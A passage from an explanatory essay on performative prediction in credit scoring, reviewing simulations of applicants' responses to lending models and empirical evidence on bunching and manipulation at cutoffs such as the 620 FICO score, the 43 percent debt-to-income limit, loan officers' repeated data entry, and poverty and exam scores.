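Wang and colleagues compared accuracy after training the models on deliberately perturbed records. Once applicants had responded, ordinary training was more accurate at ε = 0, but the robust model was more accurate at every larger ε they tested, up to 80, and its accuracy improved as ε grew. They attribute this to the robust model pushing applicants into a pattern that makes good and bad risks easier to separate. That is hard to reconcile with the response they assumed, which moves everyone by the same amount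 and so leaves the two groups as separable as before. The improvement must come from the weights and threshold that the training produces.

### When lenders see only the loans they made

All of these simulations let the lender learn whether each applicant defaulted. Real lenders don't observe whether the people they reject would have repaid, a problem known as *selective labels*. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted applicants can lead to a model as far from the right one as the permitted range allows, even if nobody responds to the rule.

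Their simulation starts from a dataset of FICO credit scores. Let α be a person's true chance of repaying and p the chance that the model predicts. After each round, the person's score changes by

ε(α − 0.5)p.

If α is 0.9 and p is 0.8, the score rises by 0.32ε, or 16 units when ε is 50. If α is below one half, the score falls. The chance of repayment changes with the score, so this formula represents people whose finances improve or worsen rather than gaming. The ε here multiplies a different quantity from the ε in Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, so the two values are not comparable.

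Valdrighi and colleagues ran 400 rounds with 100,000 simulated applicants per round, and set ε to 50, 90 and 150. The lender also aimed for similar average predictions for Black and white applicants. Their method uses data on similar accepted applicants to estimate a range for rejected applicants' chance of repayment, and guards against the worst case in that range. It came closer to the stable point than any alternative they tested, and its loss was close to that of a lender who saw every outcome. Khorsandi and colleagues' use of past data had helped in the resample-if-rejected simulation, but here it did no better than training on only the latest accepted applicants.

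The method requires the lender to know how quickly the chance of repayment can change with the score. A 50 percent error in this rate, in either direction, left the loss at 0.336. It changed the final distance from the stable point, which was 0.212 without the error, to between 0.159 and 0.282.

The lender accepts applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is at least one half, but the scores respond to the prediction rather than to this decision. Someone with a prediction of 0.49 gets no loan, yet their score changes almost as much as that of someone at 0.51 who gets one. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that if scores responded to the decision, the sensitivity condition could fail, and that researchers have rarely studied this case.

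### What the real records contribute

The real records give these simulations a realistic starting point, with correlated features that predict default imperfectly. This makes the simulations a reasonable way to test whether retraining converges when the theorem's conditions fail, how many rounds it takes and whether one method does better than another. The results hold only for the response that the researchers assumed, and the performance of Khorsandi and colleagues' method can change considerably with the set-up.

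The same records cannot show which response is realistic, because each borrower appears in the Kaggle data only once and researchers cannot see what that person would have done under another rule. A researcher can assume that everyone shifts equally or that people just below a cutoff jump to it, and the data cannot rule out either assumption. Researchers also choose the value of ε, so retraining that converges at ε = 10 in a simulation is not evidence of whether the ε of real applicants is nearer to 0.01 or 1,000.

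The people in the Kaggle data were already borrowers, and lenders had been using credit scores for decades by 2011, yet Perdomo and colleagues treat this group as the population before any model is in use. Some of them may have paid down a card before applying for credit, or become an authorised user on someone else's card, to raise their scores. The data may also leave out many people whom lenders rejected, since a person needs a debt before they can fall 90 days behind on it.

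Evidence about how applicants respond to a scoring rule has to come from data on real applicants before and after the rule changes. Bracale and colleagues designed their method for such data, but they had to simulate the data from after the change.

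## Credit score distributions around the 620 cutoff

The best-known evidence on how people respond to a lending cutoff comes from FICO scores in 2003, when lenders commonly used 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that fully informed applicants would have left a gap below 620 and a spike at it, but the scores appear continuous and cover the whole range from 300 to 850. They conclude that people best-responding to a cutoff of 620 could not have produced this distribution, though they acknowledge in a footnote that lenders may use other information and different cutoffs.

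### Whose scores they are

The example comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), a paper about whether lending rules treat racial groups fairly. The paper's "FICO data" are in fact TransRisk scores, which the credit bureau TransUnion calculates with its own formula.

The sample was used for the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), and Avery and colleagues later used it to simulate piggybacking. TransUnion gave the Board the records of 301,536 people, chosen at random from everyone with a credit file on 30 June 2003. About a fifth of them had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts. Few of the rest are likely to have been applying for a mortgage on that date.

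A spike at a FICO score of 620 would be hard to see in these data. Two formulas often give the same person different scores, so applicants with a FICO score of exactly 620 would have had a range of TransRisk scores. The Federal Reserve Board also converted the scores to ranks from 0 to 100. People at the 5 percent point of the distribution got a 5, people at the 10 percent point got a 10, and the Board interpolated in between. Every five-point band therefore holds 5 percent of people, even if many of them share one raw score. To convert the ranks back to a scale from 300 to 850, a researcher needs a separate table of how many people fall below each score, and a spike at 620 would be visible only if that table were detailed enough.

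A 2008 version of *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence that the population's scores are smoothly distributed. It includes a plot of actual FICO scores across the US population in 2004, which also has no visible jump at 620.

### How 620 became a cutoff

Mortgage lenders began using FICO scores in the mid-1990s. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011), trace the 620 cutoff to instructions that Fannie Mae and its competitor Freddie Mac gave lenders. Fannie Mae reported in 1995 that borrowers with scores of 620 or less were a very small share of the total but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. The same year, Freddie Mac sent lenders a letter setting out three levels of review. Above 660, a basic review was enough. Between 620 and 660, the lender had to examine the whole credit history. Below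 620, it had to make a "particularly detailed review" and treat the score as a strong sign that the borrower was not willing enough to repay. Fannie Mae set similar tiers in 1997.

Neither company refused to buy loans to borrowers with scores below 620. Fannie Mae had no minimum score until 2008, and its 1997 guidance allowed an underwriter to approve a borrower with a lower score if other factors made up for it.

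Underwriting software made the cutoff sharper. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector calculated risk as a smooth function of the score, but applied overriding rules to some groups, including people below 620. An application at 620 was therefore more likely to get automatic approval than a similar one at 619, which was more likely to go to a human underwriter. *Credit Score Doctors* (Hu, Huang and Simonov, 2020) cites lenders who said that manual underwriting took about two working days, compared with 60 to 90 minutes using Fannie Mae's software. Lenders also used these programs for loans that they kept or sold to other investors, so the cutoff spread through the market.

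In 2003, applicants who reached 620 had an easier application and a better chance of approval. This reward is smaller than the guaranteed acceptance in the best-response example, but fully informed applicants raising their scores would still stop at exactly 620.

### Everyone, applicants and borrowers

Three score distributions matter here, covering everyone with a credit file, people who apply for a mortgage, and people who get one. In strategic classification, D(θ) describes the applicants. The 2003 data cover everyone with a credit file, and the most detailed evidence at 620 covers borrowers, whose score distribution does jump there.

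Bubb and Kaufman used a database that covers more than half of outstanding US mortgages. Their histogram of loans made from 2003 to 2007 rises in steps at 600, 620, 660, 680 and 700. Among jumbo loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, they count 1,530 borrowers with a score of 619 and 3,238 with a score of 620.

Keys and colleagues examined more than a million subprime home loans made from 2001 to 2006. Lenders had securitised all of them, selling them to be pooled and resold to investors. The number of loans with little or no documentation of the borrower's income roughly doubled at a credit score of 620. Fully documented loans had a jump of similar size at 600 but none at 620.

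Hu and colleagues also found jumps in the distribution of homebuyers' scores. Most were at 620 or a multiple of 20 points away from it, though the positions varied somewhat from year to year. Their main dataset contains Equifax's own risk score, so a jump in one score can apparently carry over, at least in part, to a score calculated with a different formula.

Such jumps in the number of loans can arise because lenders approve more people at 620 than at 619, even if no one changes a score. They can also arise because people just below 620 wait to apply or raise their scores first. Loan records leave out people whom lenders refused, so we cannot distinguish these causes by counting loans.

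### The dispute over the jump in loans

Keys and colleagues found that low-documentation loans just above 620 defaulted 10 to 25 percent more often than those just below, although a higher score should mean a safer borrower. They attributed this to securitisation. Investors followed a rule of thumb and bought loans at 620 more readily than loans at 619. Lenders who expected to sell a loan had less reason to check the borrower carefully, so they approved more people at 620 and missed more bad risks.

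Bubb and Kaufman argue that lenders checked less at 620 because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told them to. A detailed review costs roughly the same for every applicant and is worth the money only when default is fairly likely, so it makes sense to stop doing them at some score. Fewer checks lead to more loans and more defaults just above the cutoff, whether or not lenders sell the loans. For loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, Bubb and Kaufman estimate that the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from a base of 23.2 percent. The share of loans that lenders sold did not rise there, and they estimate that it fell by 0.6 points.

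Keys and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of explanation using 2002 laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey. The laws made investors wary of loans from those states, and legislators later softened the laws. While the strict versions were in force, the jump in the number of securitised loans at the cutoff shrank by about 95 percent, and it returned soon afterwards. Some of that fall may reflect a smaller market. Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and they find no effect on the share of loans that lenders sold.

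The two sides continued to disagree. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) extended their analysis to loans that banks had kept, and reported that securitisation affected the screening of low-documentation subprime loans through both the share sold and the time it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman maintain in the published version of their paper (2014) that the cutoffs cannot be used to measure the effect of securitisation on screening, because they came from guidelines for the lenders who made the loans.

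Both sides attribute the jump at 620 to what lenders did, and both treat potential borrowers at 619 and 620 as alike because the distribution of scores in the population is smooth. But applicants are a small part of the population, so the distribution of their scores could jump at 620 without visibly changing the distribution for the whole population.

### Tests for manipulation by borrowers

Gaming would also produce more loans and more defaults just above 620, if some people reached the cutoff without becoming safer borrowers. These people would not have to default much more often than other borrowers. Suppose lenders made 50 loans at 619, of which 5 percent defaulted, and 100 at 620, of which 6 percent defaulted. The 50 extra loans account for 3.5 extra defaults, a rate of 7 percent. The extra borrowers could be people whom lenders checked less carefully, people who gamed their scores,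 or some of each.

Keys and colleagues tested for manipulation in two ways, the first of which used the state laws again. According to Fair Isaac, it takes three to six months to improve a score, so if gaming caused the extra defaults above 620, they should have taken time to reappear after legislators softened the laws. Instead, the extra defaults reappeared among loans made within six months of the change. But six months is long enough to improve a score even by Fair Isaac's estimate, and some methods are faster. Dana needed only a few weeks, and Hu and colleagues cite a Fair Isaac scientist who said in 2015 that a score can improve within a month.

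The second test, which Keys and colleagues describe in a footnote, followed borrowers' scores after they got the loan. A temporary boost should fade, but borrowers just above 620 were no more likely than those just below to see their scores fall within a quarter. A quarter may be too short to detect the decline, since Hu and colleagues found that homebuyers' average scores peaked one quarter after the purchase and then declined. The comparison could also miss gaming if some of the people just below 620 had tried to reach the cutoff and fallen short.

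Neither test supports the idea that gaming caused the jump, but a moderate amount of it could have escaped both.

### What a smooth distribution can hide

A hypothetical example shows how much gaming a smooth distribution of scores in the population could hide. Suppose there are 5,000 people at each score from 600 to 639, so that 100,000 are below the 620 cutoff and 100,000 are at or above it. At every score, 5 percent are applying for a mortgage. Half of the applicants below 620 raise their scores and end up spread evenly between 620 and 639. These 2,500 people are 2.5 percent of the group below the cutoff.

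| | At each score from 600 to 619 | At each score from 620 to 639 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before gaming | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Everyone, after gaming | 4,875 | 5,125 |
| Applicants, before gaming | 250 | 250 |
| Applicants, after gaming | 125 | 375 |

The number of applicants triples at the cutoff, but the number of people rises by only 5 percent. If each score near 620 accounted for 0.2 percent of the Federal Reserve Board's 232,467 usable records, there would be about 465 records per score. Counts of that size typically vary by about 22, or nearly 5 percent, by chance alone, so the rise would not stand out between adjacent scores. A test that pooled 20 scores on each side of the cutoff might detect it, if the test could account for the distribution's natural slope.

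The result depends on people landing at different scores. If all 2,500 had stopped at exactly 620, 7,500 people would have that score instead of 5,000, and the spike would be obvious in a histogram. The smooth FICO distribution from 2004 is therefore reasonable evidence that that many applicants were not stopping at exactly 620. But if only 0.5 percent of people were applying, the spike would add just 5 percent to the number of people at 620 and be easy to miss.

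The true share of people applying for a mortgage at any one time is probably well below 5 percent. In the Federal Reserve Board's sample, 62.4 percent had at least one inquiry on their file from the previous two years, but that figure includes inquiries for all kinds of credit.

Loan records also put a rough upper limit on the gaming. If lenders were at least as willing to lend at 620 as at 619, and people were just as likely to accept an offer, then the number of applicants cannot have jumped by more than the number of loans. The number of jumbo loans slightly more than doubled at the cutoff. In the example, a jump of that size in applicants would mean that about a third of those below the cutoff had crossed it. The share would be smaller if lenders' own use of the cutoff caused part of the jump in loans.

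### Other reasons for the missing jump

Lenders also used different cutoffs, which would divide one large spike into several small ones. Bubb and Kaufman suggested in the 2009 version of their paper that lenders with similar costs settle on a shared cutoff. A lender who started making detailed checks only at a slightly lower score would get applicants the others had already rejected, so small departures are unprofitable. Lenders with very different costs may settle on another cutoff. In Bubb and Kaufman's data, the jump at 620 was proportionally the largest but far from the only one.

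People also had little means of raising their score to exactly 620 and stopping there. The formula was secret, and according to Hu and colleagues, most consumers could not see their credit report without applying for a loan until a 2003 law gave them a free one each year. The Board's sample dates from June 2003, before Congress passed that law. No bank offered its cardholders FICO score monitoring until Washington Mutual did in 2007.

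Hu and colleagues also have more direct evidence against the idea that people raise their scores just enough to reach a cutoff. Among people who had recently crossed one, those whose scores had risen more were more likely to buy a home. If each point took money or effort to gain and people knew where the cutoff was, they would stop as soon as they reached it, and home purchases would most often follow small rises.

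If people aimed at 620 and missed because they could not see their scores, their behaviour fits the noisy-response model. If there were few applicants, or they were aiming at many different cutoffs, even fully informed people could have produced a distribution that looks smooth. Hardly anyone may have tried to reach a cutoff. The data rule out a population in which everyone below 620 knows the cutoff and moves to it whenever doing so is easy enough, which is what Jagadeesan and colleagues set out to show. But the data don't favour the noisy-response model over one in which nobody responds.

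The age of the data also matters because many people can now check their scores every month or even in real time. Applicants today may therefore be much better able to aim for a score above 620 than those of 2003.

### One distribution under one set of rules

Even a perfect histogram of applicants' FICO scores in 2003 would show D(θ) only for the rules lenders were using at the time. Sensitivity and aggregate smoothness both depend on how the distribution would change under another rule, which the histogram could not show.

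Suppose lenders in the example above raise the cutoff from 620 to 640. If nobody games, the applicants' scores stay the same. If half of the applicants up to 20 points short of the cutoff game their way over it, wherever it is set, those between 600 and 619 stop gaming and half of those between 620 and 639 start. In that case, the number of applicants at each score from 620 to 639 falls from 375 to 125. Before the change, the histograms of everyone's scores in the two cases would have looked almost the same.

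Freddie Mac's 1995 letter made such a change by introducing a 620 cutoff to many lenders that had not used one. Applicants' scores from before and after the letter would be more informative than histograms from 2003, but underwriting software spread in the same years, which would make it hard to isolate the letter's effect.

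## Other cutoffs, with and without bunching

Although the FICO distribution is smooth, economists have found bunching at cutoffs in mortgage debt ratios, disaster loans, exam marks and poverty scores. Bunching is an excess of people just on the favourable side of a cutoff, often with too few just on the other side. Economists have usually found it where someone knew the cutoff and could set the number themselves.

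### How economists measure bunching

To measure bunching, a researcher must estimate how many people would have scored near the cutoff if it had not existed. The usual method fits a smooth curve to the rest of the histogram and extends it through the scores near the cutoff. The difference between the curve and the actual counts gives the excess on one side of the cutoff and the shortfall on the other. If people needed a score of at least 60, for example, bunching would appear as an excess at or just above 60 and a shortfall just below it.

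| Score | Expected from the curve | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| 58 | 98 | 60 | −38 |
| 59 | 96 | 50 | −46 |
| 60 | 94 | 180 | +86 |
| 61 | 92 | 110 | +18 |

The shortfall below the cutoff is 114 people and the excess above it is 104. If everyone in the excess came from just below, 104 of the 294 people expected at 57 to 59, or 35 percent, moved up. The other 10 missing people presumably stayed away.

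A related method, the density test, fits a separate curve on each side of the cutoff and compares their heights there. It can detect a jump but doesn't estimate how many people moved.

Both methods assume that the histogram would otherwise be smooth. That assumption fails if people tend to report round numbers or if an older cutoff lies nearby. Neither method shows who changed the number or whether the change made anyone a safer borrower.

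### A debt-to-income limit for large mortgages

In January 2014, a new American rule exposed lenders to lawsuits if they failed to check that a mortgage borrower could repay. The rule protected lenders from most of this risk if the loan met certain conditions, including that the borrower's debt payments took up no more than 43 percent of income. Loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy were exempt from the 43 percent limit, so the limit mainly affected jumbo loans.

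In *Regulating Household Leverage*, DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2019) studied the change using about 1.2 million fixed-rate home-purchase loans from 2010 to 2015, of which more than 140,000 were jumbo. They could not use the usual smooth curve because the histogram already had a large drop at 45 percent, the ratio above which Fannie Mae's software turned down most loans. Many banks applied the same limit to loans that Fannie Mae could not buy.

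The researchers used the exempt loans to predict what would have happened to jumbo loans without the rule. Suppose that in 2013 there were 60 jumbo loans with a ratio of 44 percent for every 1,000 with a ratio of 38 percent or less. If the corresponding figure for exempt loans rose from 70 to 75 in 2014, the method predicts that the jumbo figure would also have risen by 5, to 65. Any shortfall from 65 is the effect of the rule. When they tried the method on the years 2000 to 2013, before the rule existed, its median error was below 1 percent, and more than half of its predictions were within 10 percent of the actual count.

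In 2014, the number of jumbo loans fell by more than half between a debt-to-income ratio of 43 percent and one of 44 percent, although the method predicted nearly equal numbers. About 35 percent of the loans expected above the limit were missing: 20 percent appeared at or just below it instead, and 15 percent disappeared. Including adjustable-rate loans, which often have lower initial payments, raised the share that moved to about a third and lowered the share that disappeared to 10 percent.

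Lenders probably caused much of this bunching. They charged only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more interest above the limit. Earlier estimates of how borrowers react to interest rates imply that this would reduce their borrowing by at most 0.45 percent. But the average jumbo borrower above the limit in 2013 would have had to borrow about 4.4 percent less to get under it, and even less if they had other debts. DeFusco and colleagues conclude that many lenders were unwilling to lend above 43 percent. Lending fell most among lenders that relied on brokers or other third parties to collect borrowers' documents.

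The bunching is therefore poor evidence of gaming by applicants. A borrower who takes a smaller loan really does have lower payments, whether they chose it or the lender offered nothing larger. But taking smaller loans may not have made jumbo borrowers much safer. Among jumbo loans from 2005 to 2008, the researchers found little evidence that those just above 43 percent performed worse than those just below.

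Borrowers' own choices are easier to see in the US government's disaster loans, where a household must offer its home as collateral if it borrows more than a set amount. *The Cost of Consumer Collateral* (Collier, Ellis and Keys, 2023) found bunching at that amount. From the size of the bunching, it estimates that the median borrower would give up 40 percent of the loan to avoid offering their home. Borrowers have nearly perfect control over how much they borrow, since they can ask for a specific amount.

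### Loan officers who try again

At one large European bank, a computer decided whether applicants were eligible for a consumer loan, but loan officers typed in the data. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses the bank's records of 242,011 applications handled by 5,634 officers between May 2008 and June 2010. The computer gave each applicant a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cutoff. An officer could not override a rejection but could change the data and ask for a new rating. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt. Most officers did not know that a separate risk-management system kept every attempt.

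Officers earned a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary, based on the number, size and terms of the loans they made but not on whether borrowers repaid. The average fee for making a loan was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving an applicant's rating by one step, so officers gained far more from getting an application past the cutoff than from improving its rating further.

In one case from May 2009, when the cutoff was 11, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000. The rating was 12, so the computer rejected it. The officer raised the customer's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, which didn't help, then lowered the debts to €10,000 and got an 11. After trying €19,000, which brought the rating back to 12, the officer returned to €10,000 and made the loan, all within 13 minutes.

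The bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 on 1 January 2009, which let Berg and colleagues check whether repeated entries shifted with it. The table shows the average number of attempts per application for each initial rating.

| First rating | Attempts with cutoff 14 | Attempts with cutoff 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
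| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The number of attempts jumped between ratings 14 and 15 under the old rule and between 11 and 12 under the new one. Applications rated 10 received the same number of attempts in both periods, so the recession or a general change in officers' habits is unlikely to explain the shift. Officers also made fewer attempts on applications first rated 15, which were now further from passing.

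Near the cutoff, repeated entries predicted default, which they should not have done if officers were just correcting honest mistakes. Under the old cutoff, 12.1 percent of borrowers who ended with a rating of 14 after more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1 percent of those who needed one or two. Under the new cutoff, the figures at a rating of 11 were 10.1 and 7.8 percent. At ratings further from the cutoff, the number of attempts made little consistent difference. Defaults were also more common when officers made the changes quickly, and when they lowered a customer's recorded debts or expenses. Officers could lower these by leaving something out, whereas adding income required documents.

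This is gaming in the strict sense, because the recorded data changed without any change in the borrower. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, estimates that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

A density test on the first ratings found no jump at either cutoff, but the test was not very precise and, under the new cutoff, could not have ruled out a jump of about 20 percent. A researcher who saw only those first ratings would have found no sign of the manipulation that followed. About 16 percent of the applications that failed at first had a passing rating by the last attempt, which is roughly 5,600 of all 242,011 applications. If they had all stopped exactly at the cutoff, they would have increased the number of applications with that rating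 by about 30 percent.

### Overstated assets

Borrowers can also change the data themselves. In *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, Garmaise (2015) found that significantly more US residential mortgage borrowers reported assets just above round numbers than just below. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on the loan, in a sample where 20 percent of borrowers did so. For applicants with unverified assets, the difference exceeded 40 points.

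An excess just above round numbers can occur without lying, because people often round a figure up when they don't know it exactly. Borrowers who round may also be worse at managing money, which would make them riskier even if they didn't intend to deceive. This explanation accounts for the size of the effect less well than lying does, particularly its increase when nobody checked the figure.

An effect this large implies a great deal of misreporting. Suppose that honest borrowers fall behind 20 percent of the time on both sides of a threshold, and that all misreporters are just above it. Even if every misreporter fell behind, they would have to make up about 31 percent of the group just above the threshold to raise the share of that group that falls behind to 45 percent. If misreporters fell behind 70 percent of the time, they would have to make up half of the group.

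Hu and colleagues describe these borrowers as misstating their assets to get past a cutoff, but the thresholds in the study are round numbers rather than published lending rules. Borrowers may have heard about a lender's informal rule, or just guessed that $100,000 looks better than $98,000. If enough people make the same guess, they can produce a spike where no official cutoff exists.

Garmaise found that misreporting was most common in areas with low financial literacy or little social capital. A lender could use the pattern to detect risky loans. Adding such signals to a risk model helped it identify more of them, but the model also misclassified some safe loans, since some people really have slightly more than $100,000.

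### Poverty scores, exam marks and restaurant ratings

Three examples from outside lending help separate knowledge of a rule from control over the number. In Colombia, the government used a household survey to score poverty from 0 to 100, with lower scores for poorer households. Urban households generally had to score below 47 to qualify for the main benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011) tracked the distribution of scores from 1994 to 2003 in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*. Local officials, who were responsible for the interviews, received the scoring formula in 1997. After that, far more households scored just below 47 than just above it, a gap that had not existed before. The gap was larger in places with closer mayoral elections, where officials had more to gain from giving people benefits.

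The timing alone does not rule out other changes in the same years. But a fall in living standards would not put so many families just below 47 and so few just above it, so someone must have been choosing answers with the cutoff in mind.

New York teachers graded the Regents exams, the state's high school exit exams, at their own schools and knew which marks a student needed. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie, Jacob and Rockoff, 2019) found sharp jumps in the number of students at the pass marks and estimated that teachers had inflated about 40 percent of the scores near those marks. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed its grading procedures.

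Students knew the pass mark and wanted to reach it both before and after the reforms. Jagadeesan and colleagues take the smooth distribution after the reforms as evidence that students do not behave as the best-response model predicts. But students may well have responded to the pass mark by studying harder, which would not let them score exactly 65, whereas a teacher with a paper marked 63 can look for two more points.

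*Learning from the Crowd* (Anderson and Magruder, 2012) examines restaurant ratings on Yelp, which rounds each restaurant's average review to the nearest half star. An average of 3.74 is shown as 3.5 stars, and an average of 3.75 as 4. An extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often, so owners had good reason to post fake reviews. Even so, the number of restaurants did not jump significantly at the rounding thresholds.

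Owners have much less control over their average than a teacher has over a mark. Suppose a restaurant has 10 reviews with an average of 3.7. One fake five-star review raises the average to 3.82, past the 3.75 threshold, and the next real customer may lower it again. A restaurant with 100 reviews and the same average would need four fake ones to reach 3.75. Restaurants that cheated would therefore be spread over a range of averages, although there might still be some shortage of restaurants just below the threshold. If owners bought fake reviews whatever their current average, there might be no shortage at all. The smooth distribution is good evidence against precise, widespread manipulation at the thresholds, but it doesn't show that the reviews are honest.

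### Do knowledge and control produce spikes?

In the cases compared in the table, a spike seems to appear when someone both knows the cutoff and can set the number precisely.

| Case | Who sets the number | What they know | Control over the number | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income limit | Lenders and borrowers | Exact limit | Close, through loan size and type | Yes |
| Disaster loans | Borrowers | Exact limit | Exact | Yes |
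| Bank ratings | Loan officers | Exact cutoff, with instant results | Partial, through repeated entries | In repeated entries, not in first ratings |
| Mortgage assets | Borrowers | Perhaps only that round numbers look good | Exact if nobody checks | Above round numbers |
| Colombia, before officials had the formula | Local officials and households | Not the full formula | Over survey answers | No |
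| Colombia, afterwards | Local officials and households | Formula and cutoff | Close | Yes |
| New York, before the reforms | Teachers | Exact pass mark | Close | Yes |
| New York, after the reforms | Students, through their answers | Exact pass mark | Loose | No |
| Yelp | Owners and reviewers | Rounding rule | Loose | No significant jump |

Colombia and New York are the strongest evidence for this reading. Colombian officials could already influence the survey, and the spike appeared when they learned the formula. In New York, everyone still knew the pass mark, but the spikes disappeared when teachers lost control over the marks. Neither change was a controlled experiment, but both results match what the reading predicts.

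The bank's loan officers didn't need to know the formula, because they could change a number, see the new rating within seconds and try again. An applicant who can check a credit score only once a month, and whose lender may use a different version, learns much more slowly. Dana could control her card balance to the dollar but still not know which balance would give her a score of exactly 740.

However, not everyone who knows about a cutoff and can cross it does so. Lenders and borrowers knew about the 43 percent limit and could reduce the size of a loan, but about 65 percent of the jumbo loans expected above the limit were still made there. For the average jumbo loan, the higher interest rate would cost an extra $1,700 to $2,600 over five years, which many borrowers may have preferred to buying a cheaper home or making a larger down payment. About 84 percent of applications that failed the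 bank's first rating never reached a passing one. Officers could not change an applicant's age or repayment history, and the bank checked a random sample of documents. The size of a spike therefore also depends on the reward for crossing the cutoff and on what people must do or give up to cross it.

Some spikes also appear without applicants controlling the number. The jump in the number of loans at a FICO score of 620 could have come entirely from lenders approving more people, and lenders seem to have caused much of the bunching at 43 percent. In the asset reports, applicants had control even though there was no published cutoff. A spike is good evidence that someone treated a number as important, but we need other evidence to identify who did.

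These cases are also not a random sample of cutoffs. Researchers often choose a cutoff because they have already seen a spike there, or because they need a spike to estimate something else, such as the cost of collateral in Collier and colleagues' study. The list is therefore evidence that precise responses occur, but not of how common they are.

How a spike changes when the cutoff moves matters more for the theory of retraining than the spike itself, since a spike under one rule is compatible with a finite sensitivity ε. Of the cases here, only the European bank gives detailed evidence of this. When its cutoff moved by three ratings, so did the jump in repeated entries, much as the spike in the 740 example followed the cutoff to 741. But two cutoffs can't establish how officers would react to every possible rule. The bank also tightened the cutoff without changing officers' targets, so officers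 had to meet the same targets with fewer qualifying customers and had more reason to manipulate the data. That pressure may explain part of the response, and a small change in the cutoff might have added very little pressure.

### When people learn the rule

The Colombian case also creates a problem for the distribution map D(θ), which gives one distribution for each rule. The formula and the cutoff could stay the same while the distribution of scores changed, because officials had learned how to use them.

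No value of ε makes this consistent with the sensitivity condition. If the rule is the same in both periods, the distance between θ and θ′ is zero, so the condition requires the distance between the two populations to be zero as well. The change may still be small. If 5 percent of households lowered their scores by four points each after the formula became known, the Wasserstein distance would be only 0.2 points on the 100-point scale.

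One remedy is to define the rule to include what people know about it, so that a secret formula and a published one count as different rules. Publishing the formula then changes the rule in one step, and people may respond all at once. If the information spreads slowly, as advice about card closing dates does, the population may change gradually even though the formula stays the same.

A lender who retrains can mistake a change that merely followed the new model for one the model caused. Suppose the lender adopts a new model in March, and in April a popular website explains how to raise the score that the model uses. By summer, low utilisation predicts repayment less well. The same change could have happened under the old model, so its timing doesn't show that the new weights caused it. If the lender returned to the old weights, applicants would still know what they had read.

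## Studies that follow borrowers before and after a home purchase

Records that follow the same people for years can show who has recently risen past a cutoff and how well they repay afterwards, which a histogram of scores at one moment cannot. The most detailed study of this kind is *Credit Score Doctors*, which followed Americans through the purchase of their first home. RePEc, an index of economics research, still listed it only as a working paper in 2026.

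### Moving up a tier, then buying

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York collects quarterly Equifax records on a random 5 percent of Americans with a credit file. Hu and colleagues used them to study 170,624 people who took out their first mortgage between 2000 and 2012. They left out anyone whose score was below 450 or above 740 at any point in the year before the purchase, because a very low score is hard to raise and raising a very high one brings little benefit.

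They divided the scores into three tiers: subprime (550 to 619), near-prime (620 to 679) and prime (680 to 739). In a subset of buyers with known loan terms, interest rates averaged 6.37 percent in the subprime tier, 6.01 percent in near-prime and 5.80 percent in prime. They counted a person as having crossed if their tier was higher than a year earlier. A rise from 605 to 630 counted, but a rise from 640 to 665, also 25 points, did not because both scores are near-prime.

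People who had crossed in the past year were 2.2 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to buy in a given quarter than others with the same current score. Everyone in the main sample eventually bought a home, so this result concerns only the timing of purchases. The effect is large, because only about 3 percent of those who had not yet bought did so in an average quarter. The difference is smaller without adjusting for current score. The study's summary figures imply that about 3.5 percent of people who had recently crossed bought in a given quarter, compared with 2.6 percent of the rest.

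The effect grew from 1.1 points in 2000–2003 to 3.7 in 2004–2007 and 4.0 in 2008–2011. Part of that growth may occur because people leave the sample once they buy, so the remaining pool shrinks and a larger share of it buys each quarter, regardless of how scores change.

If a lender refuses people with a score of 610 and accepts them at 620, borrowers will tend to buy soon after crossing the cutoff even if none of them gamed their scores. The timing alone is therefore not a sign of gaming.

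### Good citizens or cosmetic surgery

Hu and colleagues set out two explanations. Under the "good citizen" hypothesis, people put their finances in order before buying a home, so their risk falls as their score rises, which is improvement, as in Luis's case. Under the "cosmetic surgery" hypothesis, people raise their scores without becoming safer, or buy when their score happens to be high. Their scores should drop after the purchase, and they should fall behind on payments more often than other buyers who had the same score.

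Among near-prime buyers, the scores of those who had recently risen into the tier drifted down after the purchase, while the scores of those who had been there for a year rose slightly and stayed up. A new mortgage can lower a score for a while, but both groups had just taken one out, so that effect alone does not explain the difference.

Crossers also repaid less well. The table shows the share of buyers with at least one account of any kind that was 90 or more days overdue, in collections or in similarly serious trouble.

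| Tier at purchase | Within one year, stayed | Within one year, crossed | Within four years, stayed | Within four years, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 24.4% | 32.6% | 48.7% | 58.0% |
| Near-prime | 7.7% | 10.7% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Prime | 1.9% | 3.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |

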